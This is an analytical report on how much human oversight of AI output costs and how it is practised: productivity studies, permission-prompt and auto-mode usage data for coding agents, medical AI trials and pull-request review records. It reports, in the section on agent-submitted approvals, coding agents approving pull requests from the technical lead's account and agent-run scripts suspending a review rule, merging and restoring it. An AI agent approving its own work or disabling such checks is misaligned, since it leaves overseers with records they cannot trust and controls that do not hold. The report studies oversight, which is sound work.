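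Human effort in this model includes coordination and design decisions as well as review, and the data don't separate them. The researchers fit the two values to the autocomplete results alone, call the model highly stylized and don't claim that it identifies the true production process. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT Sloan, Demirer says some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people must finish because AI does them badly, and these would remain even without review. The study also leaves out most internal business software, where formal approvals may matter more.

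### The 25% gain from fewer permission prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, among Claude Code customers on its Teams and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than other users. If the prompts caused the whole difference, they would be reducing the other users' output by a fifth.

However, auto mode was optional when Anthropic made the comparison, and people who choose such a setting are likely to differ from people who don't. Suppose that some developers ship 12 pull requests a month and others ship eight, whichever mode they use. If 75% of auto mode users are the faster kind, but only 20% of other developers are, auto mode users will average 11 pull requests and the others 8.8, a 25% gap even though the setting has no effect. Developers may also turn on auto mode when they have a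 lot of routine work, which would raise their output that month anyway.

Demirer and colleagues checked how large this bias might be by applying their method to developers who had started using Docker, a software packaging tool unrelated to AI. Several months later, those developers were still making about 23% more commits than the comparison group. Docker may have helped them work faster, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Even so, a careful matched comparison for an unrelated tool produced a gap almost as large as Anthropic's. Anthropic's announcement describes no matching and doesn't specify whether the comparison group answered prompts or had switched them off.

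Anthropic could produce a better estimate by comparing how output changed in two groups of customers. On August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans but left it optional for Enterprise customers. Comparing the changes would remove many, though not all, of the fixed differences between the groups. Until someone does that, the 25% is best treated as a sign that heavy users like the setting.

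### Clinicians who check AI output

Medicine has the best evidence on staff needs because researchers there have randomly assigned patients and doctors to different review arrangements. The largest example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists in this group could see the AI's results.

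Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* (2026), including the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI group would do no worse, and the results showed that it did not. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms among healthy women.

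MASAI is unusual because it measured both the labor saved and the errors that might have resulted. Its results support removing one of two readers from most cases, but provide no evidence about removing both. The remaining reader also got AI help when the second was removed, so the trial can't show what would happen if a clinic cut readers without giving the remaining ones any help.

The trial recorded the number of readings but not how long they took. In an earlier report, Lång and colleagues (2023) assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in the full trial come to about 970 hours, a little over half a working year for one person. The real saving would be smaller if the mammograms that still needed two readers took longer than average to read.

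Two studies directly timed clinicians who received AI drafts of replies to patients, and neither found that the drafts saved time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, some of whom received drafts. Those physicians spent 21.8% more time reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, and they took about as long to reply as before. Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford and found no significant change in time. The clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts on average and reported feeling less burdened.

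The likely explanation is that checking a draft takes much of the time that writing a reply would have taken. A clinician has to read the patient's message with or without a draft, and using a draft means also reading it, comparing it with the message and correcting any errors. Since the clinicians in both studies were free to ignore the drafts, the averages may combine large time savings on routine questions with losses on others. Whether an organization should count the checking time as a cost of review depends on whether it had budgeted for faster replies, since checking would then use up the expected saving.

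AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note, have done somewhat better. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe reduced the time spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so skipping the check to save more time would be unwise. The trial's time logs combine checking the draft with any remaining writing, so they don't show how long careful checking takes.

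### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission's explanatory memorandum for its 2021 AI Act proposal estimated what human oversight would cost organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as banks that score loan applicants. It valued the time they would spend on oversight at roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year, where oversight was appropriate and depending on the use. This estimate excludes the supplier's costs of designing and documenting the system.

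At an assumed labor cost of €40 an hour, that annual budget of €5,000 to €8,000 pays for 125 to 200 hours of review. If each review takes six minutes, it covers 1,250 to 2,000 cases a year, or about five to eight each working day. A small employer that uses AI to rank a few hundred job applicants a year could stay well within it.

High-volume users could not cover their reviews with a flat annual figure. The firm in the previous section's example, with 1,000 cases a month and six-minute reviews, would spend 1,200 hours a year, or €48,000 at the same rate. Even after the reduction in MASAI, the AI group's mammograms needed about 1,200 hours of reading at 50 an hour, and radiologists cost far more than €40 an hour. Those hours include diagnostic work that a clinic would have to do even without AI, so they shouldn't all be counted as oversight. But the cost of review still grows with every case.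 A flat figure is a reasonable budget for supervising a system and intervening occasionally, but it is much too low for approving each of the system's decisions.

### The figures side by side

Few of the studies measured both active time and delay. The percentages in the table are changes from each study's own comparison group or period, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Task | Reviewer's active time | Delay | Source and design |
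|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code, 2025 report | Not measured | Time in review up 91% | Faros; vendor data, low against high AI use in 1,255 teams |
| Reviewing code, 2026 report | Not measured | Median time in review up 441.5%; median wait for first review up 156.6% | Faros; same method, over 4,000 teams |
| Reviewing AI-written pull requests | Not measured | About 20% longer from first review to merge | He and colleagues; records of one company |
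| Checking AI output while programming | About 9% of working time, or 11 minutes in two hours | Not applicable | METR; randomized trial, 16 developers, screen recordings |
| Reading mammograms | 44.2% fewer readings; 1.2 minutes each, assumed | Not measured | MASAI; randomized trial, about 106,000 women |
| Answering patients from AI drafts | Reading time up 21.8% | No significant change in reply time | Tai-Seale and colleagues; comparison of 122 physicians |
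| Completing AI-drafted clinical notes | Total note time down 9.5% with one scribe, no significant change with the other | Not measured | Lukac and colleagues; randomized trial, 238 physicians |
| Overseeing a high-risk AI system | 125 to 200 hours a year at €40 an hour | Not estimated | European Commission; forecast from 2021 |

The most important missing measurements are how many minutes a competent reviewer needs for an agent's pull request and what share of the faults they find in that time. Either number alone is of little use, since a reviewer can always save time by reading less. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that would record both, giving developers either the code change alone or the change with varying amounts of information about how the agent produced it. Among the 50 documents they reviewed on alternatives to the pull request, most measurements came from vendors, and none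 tested whether the alternatives improved review.

Nobody has a good measure of how much time interruptions waste either. Faros reports that developers work on 67.4% more pull requests a day when AI use is high, but it doesn't report how long they take to regain concentration after each switch. Permission prompts pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Answering one takes a second or two, but the agent may have been idle for 20 minutes because its user was at lunch.

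Estimates of what delay costs are also mostly guesswork. A two-day wait matters very little for a feature due next month but a great deal for a security fix. Firms record how long changes wait much more often than what the wait cost them. They also rarely record how much sound work reviewers wrongly send back, or what senior staff would have done with the hours they spend reviewing.

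## Usage data on permission settings in AI agents

Vendors' logs can show whether people keep a checkpoint when they are free to switch it off, which timing studies can't. Coding agents are the best place to look because users can go from approving commands by hand to approving none by changing one setting. However, only the vendor has the full logs. It chooses which figures to publish, and it usually earns more when agents run for longer.

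### Auto-approve and interruptions among experienced users

The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers sessions in Claude Code and requests to Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products. At that time, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data cover all interactive sessions from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The auto-approve rate rises smoothly with the number of sessions a user has completed, which Anthropic sees as a sign of growing trust.

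Some of the rise may come from differences between heavy and light users. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five sessions a day or more. The far end of the curve therefore includes only heavy users, some of whom may have turned prompts off in their first week. If lighter users keep their prompts but never get near 750 sessions, the curve will climb even if nobody changes their habits. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to follow the same users from early sessions to later ones.

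More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. The study defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Even when users interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt only about once every 110 actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt sets off around 10 actions on average.

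### Less oversight, or monitoring in place of approval

These figures most obviously suggest that people supervise agents less as they get used to them. Anthropic instead thinks experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. That conclusion suits a company that sells agents, so it is worth checking what the interruptions were for.

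Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of these categories is specifically about dangerous actions, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

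Watching also gives a person less time to react than an approval gate does. Someone watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but is unlikely to stop a single irreversible command, such as deleting a folder, which can finish in under a second. Constant watching is also less plausible when turns are long. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

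Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may reasonably step in less often when the agent makes fewer mistakes. But the drop shows that more auto-approval doesn't always come with more intervention.

Independent surveys give some support to both readings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not add safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all respondents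 logged or audited what their agents did.

The developers' reasons for intervening resemble those in Anthropic's logs. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed a separate group of practitioners. In that survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, but fewer (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and people are more likely to overstate how careful they are than to understate it.

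Experienced users therefore seem to monitor their agents, mostly to keep the work on course. There is much less evidence that monitoring protects them from a single harmful action, which permission prompts are mainly meant to prevent.

### Human involvement on the public API

Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for example to run a program or send an email. Claude read each call along with its instructions and conversation history, then judged whether a person was involved. 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

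The 73% estimate counts actions where a human was "involved in some way", a much looser standard than approval, and it is probably still too high. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. If a tenth of the positive judgments were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. Customers may also review the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see, so the 73% is best treated as a ceiling on the human involvement visible in the transcripts. It is weak evidence about how often people review the finished work.

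Sampling by tool call also gives busy agents more weight. If ten firms each run a supervised agent that makes 10 calls, and an eleventh runs an unsupervised agent that makes 900, only 10% of the calls have a human involved, although ten of the eleven firms supervise their agents. The 73% therefore doesn't measure the share of companies, or of agents, with a human in the loop.

Human involvement was lower on complex tasks. Claude found it in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The second explanation is a guess, because Anthropic couldn't measure users' experience on the API.

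Complexity is also different from danger. Writing a compiler is hard but fairly harmless, while deleting a customer database takes one line. So the gap doesn't mean that people leave the riskiest actions unsupervised, only that firms weren't adding human involvement as tasks got harder.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls. Programmers can run tests and compare versions of a file, so they can often check an agent's work without approving each step. Anthropic expects any move from approval to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

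### Permission settings by mid-2026

Anthropic reported in its August announcement that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans come from the same announcement.

The 62% includes anyone who did either of these things once, so it counts a programmer who silenced prompts for one harmless command the same as one who turned off nearly all of them. The 25% is a better guide to how much work goes ahead without prompts, but it counts sessions, so heavy users affect it more.

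The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that users saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, which would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3%. If users had mainly been turning off prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts should have been riskier and refusals should have risen. The agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have paid less attention.

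Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions helps explain the difference between plans and prompts. Claude sorted the decisions in each session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Permission prompts concern details of execution, which most users have already delegated.

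Many users also write allow rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created one for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share grows by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a Python script can do almost anything on the machine. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who had effectively allowed any shell command could be either 48% or about 24%.

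Outsiders can check these claims to a limited extent because some developers accidentally publish their settings. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed the agent to delete files, and 19.7% allowed it to push code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained a rule that denied the agent anything. UpGuard has an interest in alarming people about security, and developers who publish these files may be less careful than most. But the gap between allow and deny rules is so large that sampling problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

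UpGuard notes that after repeated approvals, Claude Code suggests a rule that may cover a command with any arguments. So a programmer who only wants to stop approving the same test script can end up allowing every Python script.

### The new default

Anthropic launched auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, as a preview. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a command before they could select it. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on some plans, citing an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of flagged sessions. It has since extended the default twice.

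| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode became the default | Who still started with manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise, API and cloud customers who had not opted in; people who had pinned manual mode; teams whose administrator had set it |
| By September 28 | Terminal and VS Code sessions generally, from version 2.1.283 | People and organizations that had set manual mode themselves |
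| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise organizations that had not yet switched; people who had chosen manual mode |

The September date comes from *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), which described the new version's default on September 28, so the change may have come earlier. Anthropic's documentation confirms that the version no longer limits the default to certain plans. In October, auto mode expanded beyond the coding tool to apps whose users presumably include many people who couldn't judge a shell command.

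A default matters more than an optional setting because many people never change it. Under the old default, more than half of sessions involved some manual approval, even among users who had reached 750 sessions. If 80% of new users never change the permission setting, switching the default from manual approval to auto mode would reduce the share who get prompts from at least 80% to at most 20%. Most users would lose the checkpoint even though they trust the agent no more than before.

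Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, makes the same point from experience. Vonk had chosen auto mode in June and accepted responsibility for the results, whereas a default also applies to people who never thought about the question. A new user who starts in auto mode may not know that permission prompts existed, unlike someone who turned them off.

A company's security policy may also rely on programmers approving each command. A software update could make that policy wrong without anyone at the company deciding to change it. Administrators can prevent this by fixing the default for the whole organization or disabling auto mode. Some have instead used these controls to make auto mode the default, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

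The new default adds oversight for some users. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, so people who had such rules now have an automated check where they had none. People who had set bypass mode as their default may see only a one-time suggestion to switch. Users who read each command could lose the most oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time. Such users can still return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut if they notice that the mode has changed.

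The change also makes later usage data harder to interpret. Before August, users had to choose full auto-approve, so a rise in the share using it was at least some evidence of trust. A rise after August could mean only that more people are starting with the new default.

### Figures from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub

OpenAI has published figures for its coding agent, Codex, which runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Before April 2026, a user could either approve actions outside the sandbox or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether to approve these actions. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval under the manual setting,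 compared with three under Auto-review.

The new Auto-review mode accounted for a majority of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so long unattended runs count for more than short supervised ones. If each Auto-review session used four times as many tokens as any other session, 20% of sessions would account for half the tokens. The figure also covers only people who work at an AI company. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that begins with "python", the same workaround found at Anthropic.

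*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex usage, found that a growing share of users delegate tasks that would take an experienced person more than a full day. Few people would want to approve every command in a task that long.

Cursor, another coding tool, has made automated review the default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on themselves. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

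GitHub (2026) offers three permission levels for its Copilot agent in the VS Code editor: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions and keeps working until it finishes the task. Users must confirm a warning the first time they select either of the less supervised levels. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) reports that with default approvals, the agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another, with many of the stops for routine steps such as checking a word count. Such interruptions might lead people to accept the warning, though two tests by one reporter are only anecdotal evidence.

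These figures can't show which vendor's users are most careful, partly because some count sessions and others count tokens, actions or chats. The products also require approval for different actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared the default rules of six coding agents before Anthropic's change. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot required approval before writing to project files, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. A tool that requires approval for routine edits produces more harmless requests, so its approval rate will be higher even if its users are equally careful.

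Anthropic's session figures also exclude non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person in the session. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Those runs have no permission prompts, so the share of all work done without prompts is probably higher than in the interactive figures.

Someone who approves no actions during a run may still read the finished code line by line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 61% of those reviewers often approved some type of action without close review. Many of them would look inattentive from their permission settings, although they may do most of their checking at the pull request.

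## Records of code review as AI writes more of the code

Pull request records can show whether people still check AI-written code once it is finished. The most detailed internal records are those He and colleagues obtained from the company where the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave He and colleagues its pull request history and the tools' usage logs. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

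The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of this came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. As an invented example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a 25% gain.

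Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of AI users with non-users would have been misleading. The design still relies on the assumption that, without AI, both groups' output would have changed at the same pace. Their output did change at a similar pace in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

By this method, AI use had raised output by about 46% by April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the other gains came as they used it more. The remainder of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the study's data don't show how much of it was due to AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewers therefore had more and longer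 pull requests to read.

### Three times the code, 1.5 times the reviewers

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the percentages understate how much code went unreviewed. The table applies the study's starting and final percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, so its numbers are approximate.

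| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

About nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. People also commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, slightly more than expected from the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. So reviewers seem to have given as much detailed feedback as before and approved the extra work without comment. Since automated tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, at most 16% had no review of any kind.

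These review figures track one company over time and aren't part of the difference-in-differences analysis, so they can't establish that AI-written code caused human review to fall. Automated review reached nearly everyone around the time of the mandate, whether or not they used AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others. The company therefore seems to have relaxed human review for all its code. The volume of code may explain this, but so may confidence in the automated reviewers or a target that rewarded merging regardless of review.

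Review also became slower where it still happened. AI-authored pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review, took about 20% longer to get from that review to merge, and drew about 9% more human comments. A shortage of reviewers' time may explain part of this, but AI-authored changes may also have been harder to review in ways that the study's controls for size and author missed.

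Delays across the company eventually fell, mainly because less code went through careful review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion, and that threshold then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

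### What the revert rate misses

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests. They might have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. He et al. take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but only some faults lead to a revert.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, there were 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. A developer who used to open 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now open 180, with 2.8 reverts. The share falls from 2% to about 1.6%, although the company undoes 40% more changes per developer.

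The study also found that AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This shows what developers use AI for, but not how often colleagues have to undo AI-written code.

Teams often correct a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old change, particularly if other code already depends on the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these pull requests fixed old faults or new ones.

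The researchers checked whether developers often opened a bug fix soon after merging an AI-authored change. Developers did so more often, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two was negligible. But the check covered only fixes by the same developer, in the same repository, within two weeks. It would miss a colleague's repair or a security flaw that nobody notices for a year. A count of faults also can't measure how well the staff still understand the code.

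### Approvals that agents submit

Anyone relying on review records also assumes that each account was used by the person it belongs to. Manji (2026) tested this assumption in *Who Approved This?*, a study of 786 pull requests merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026, at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team. At least 84% of the pull requests were linked to coding agents.

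The startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, and decided to require approval from someone other than the code's author. In the setup period before the rule took effect, 127 of 391 merges had this approval beforehand. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main codebase did, excluding routine updates by bots.

But in 71 of those 263 cases, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and a coding agent had submitted it. Manji had decided on some of these approvals and left others to the agent. Nobody recorded which, and GitHub logged them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the code change also carried an agent's marker, so an agent had probably written at least part of it.

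The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. A written comment therefore doesn't prove that a person read the code, though in this case a person did check the comment. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

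Agents could also switch the rule off, because they used an account with administrator rights. During an emergency in the week before October 3, scripts run by agents repeatedly suspended the rule, merged a change and restored it.

This was a tiny team whose leader ran many agents at once, so the 27% is weak evidence about other firms. But the same problem could affect other studies. He et al. identified automated reviewers by their account names, behavior and standard phrases, which could easily miss an agent that submits blank approvals from a person's account. If that happened at their company, even the 68% is too high.

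### Why studies of public repositories disagree

Anyone can inspect pull requests in public repositories, so there are many more studies of them than of those in private ones. The share of AI-written code that people review ranges from very little to nearly all across these studies.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the steady 14% for human-authored ones. Maintainers apparently often merged agents' work without review at first, then came to review it about as often as human work. By contrast, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

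*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote without it. For contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, the paper's abstract gives about 80%, but its detailed counts give 87%. The researchers suggest that these newcomers may be using AI for easy tasks. Some may also be established developers using a second account, which the study didn't check.

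In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Agents were thus the only reviewers for 59% of the pull requests that had any review.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in what they count as a review, whether the author of a change can be its reviewer, which projects they include and how they weight them.

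#### What counts as a review

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if somebody left a comment, so silent approvals didn't count. Under the same rule, about 21% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied would count as reviewed by a human, instead of 68%.

In repositories with both AI and human authors, people took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so their low participation isn't specific to AI-written code. But about 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work. Such an instruction suggests that somebody looked at the result, but not necessarily at the code.

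Counting only formal approvals as review also changes the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at five repositories where nearly all the agent pull requests came from a coding agent called Devin. An account other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of them but approved only 35%. Only 12% of the agent's unapproved pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, most of which the authors merged themselves. About 19% of the agent's merged pull requests lacked an outside approval, compared with 36% of people's.

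In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) describe 9,799 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (89%) as human-reviewed. They got this number by removing pull requests that only bots had reviewed, but they don't make clear whether they kept those with no comments at all. They read 364 merged pull requests and found that in 79% of them, no reviewer had visibly prompted a revision or changed the code. This suggests that "human-reviewed" often meant very little visible review, though it doesn't prove carelessness, because good code needs no revision.

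#### Whether the author counts as a reviewer

When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, the change has had an independent review only if the agent counts as its author. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is the author and nobody else has checked the work.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Averaged across projects, their merged pull requests divide up as follows:

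| People in the review discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

When the agent is counted as the author, 65.5% of its pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-authored ones. When the agent is counted as a tool, the figure drops to 25.4%, about half the human rate. The fall in unreviewed merges to 12% is based on the more generous rule, under which a comment from the person who ran the agent counts as review. Reviews by a second person increased only modestly over the same period.

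The same problem probably explains an odd result in the study by Gao and colleagues. Only 1.7% of merged pull requests opened from an agent's own account had no human feedback, compared with 79% of those a person opened with AI help. Projects may well be warier of bots, but much of the gap could come from how the study counts feedback. A developer's comments on an agent's work count as outside feedback if the agent's account opened the pull request, but not if the developer's own account did.

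#### How projects are weighted and chosen

Bodkin and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it, and still found high coverage. They studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, most of which presumably have paid staff. In February 2026, people reviewed 61.9% of merged pull requests with detectable AI use and 79.8% of the rest, a gap of about 18 percentage points. When the researchers averaged across repositories, giving more weight to those with more regular contributors, the figures were 74.6% and 76.3%, and the gap narrowed to 1.7 points. A few busy repositories that often skip review can produce this pattern. Counting every pull request equally gives a better estimate of how much code goes unreviewed, while the weighted average better reflects what most developers experience.

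A few very active accounts can also change the overall review rate. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only 24% in March 2026. By the study's monthly counts, the review rate across all accounts fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 72% two years later. Without the 42 accounts, it stayed at about 78%, so they account for essentially the whole decline. The researchers chose these accounts for volume alone and didn't check how much of their work came from AI.

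The choice of repositories has an even larger effect. Many public projects have a single maintainer and nobody else to review code. When Duma and colleagues narrowed their sample to repositories with both agent and human pull requests, the share of agent pull requests with no recorded review fell from 61% to 29%.

Their study, like those by Gao and colleagues and Peralta and colleagues, relies on AIDev, a dataset of agent pull requests released in 2025. That year, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also found that most agent work went unreviewed, so the older studies may accurately describe a habit that has since changed.

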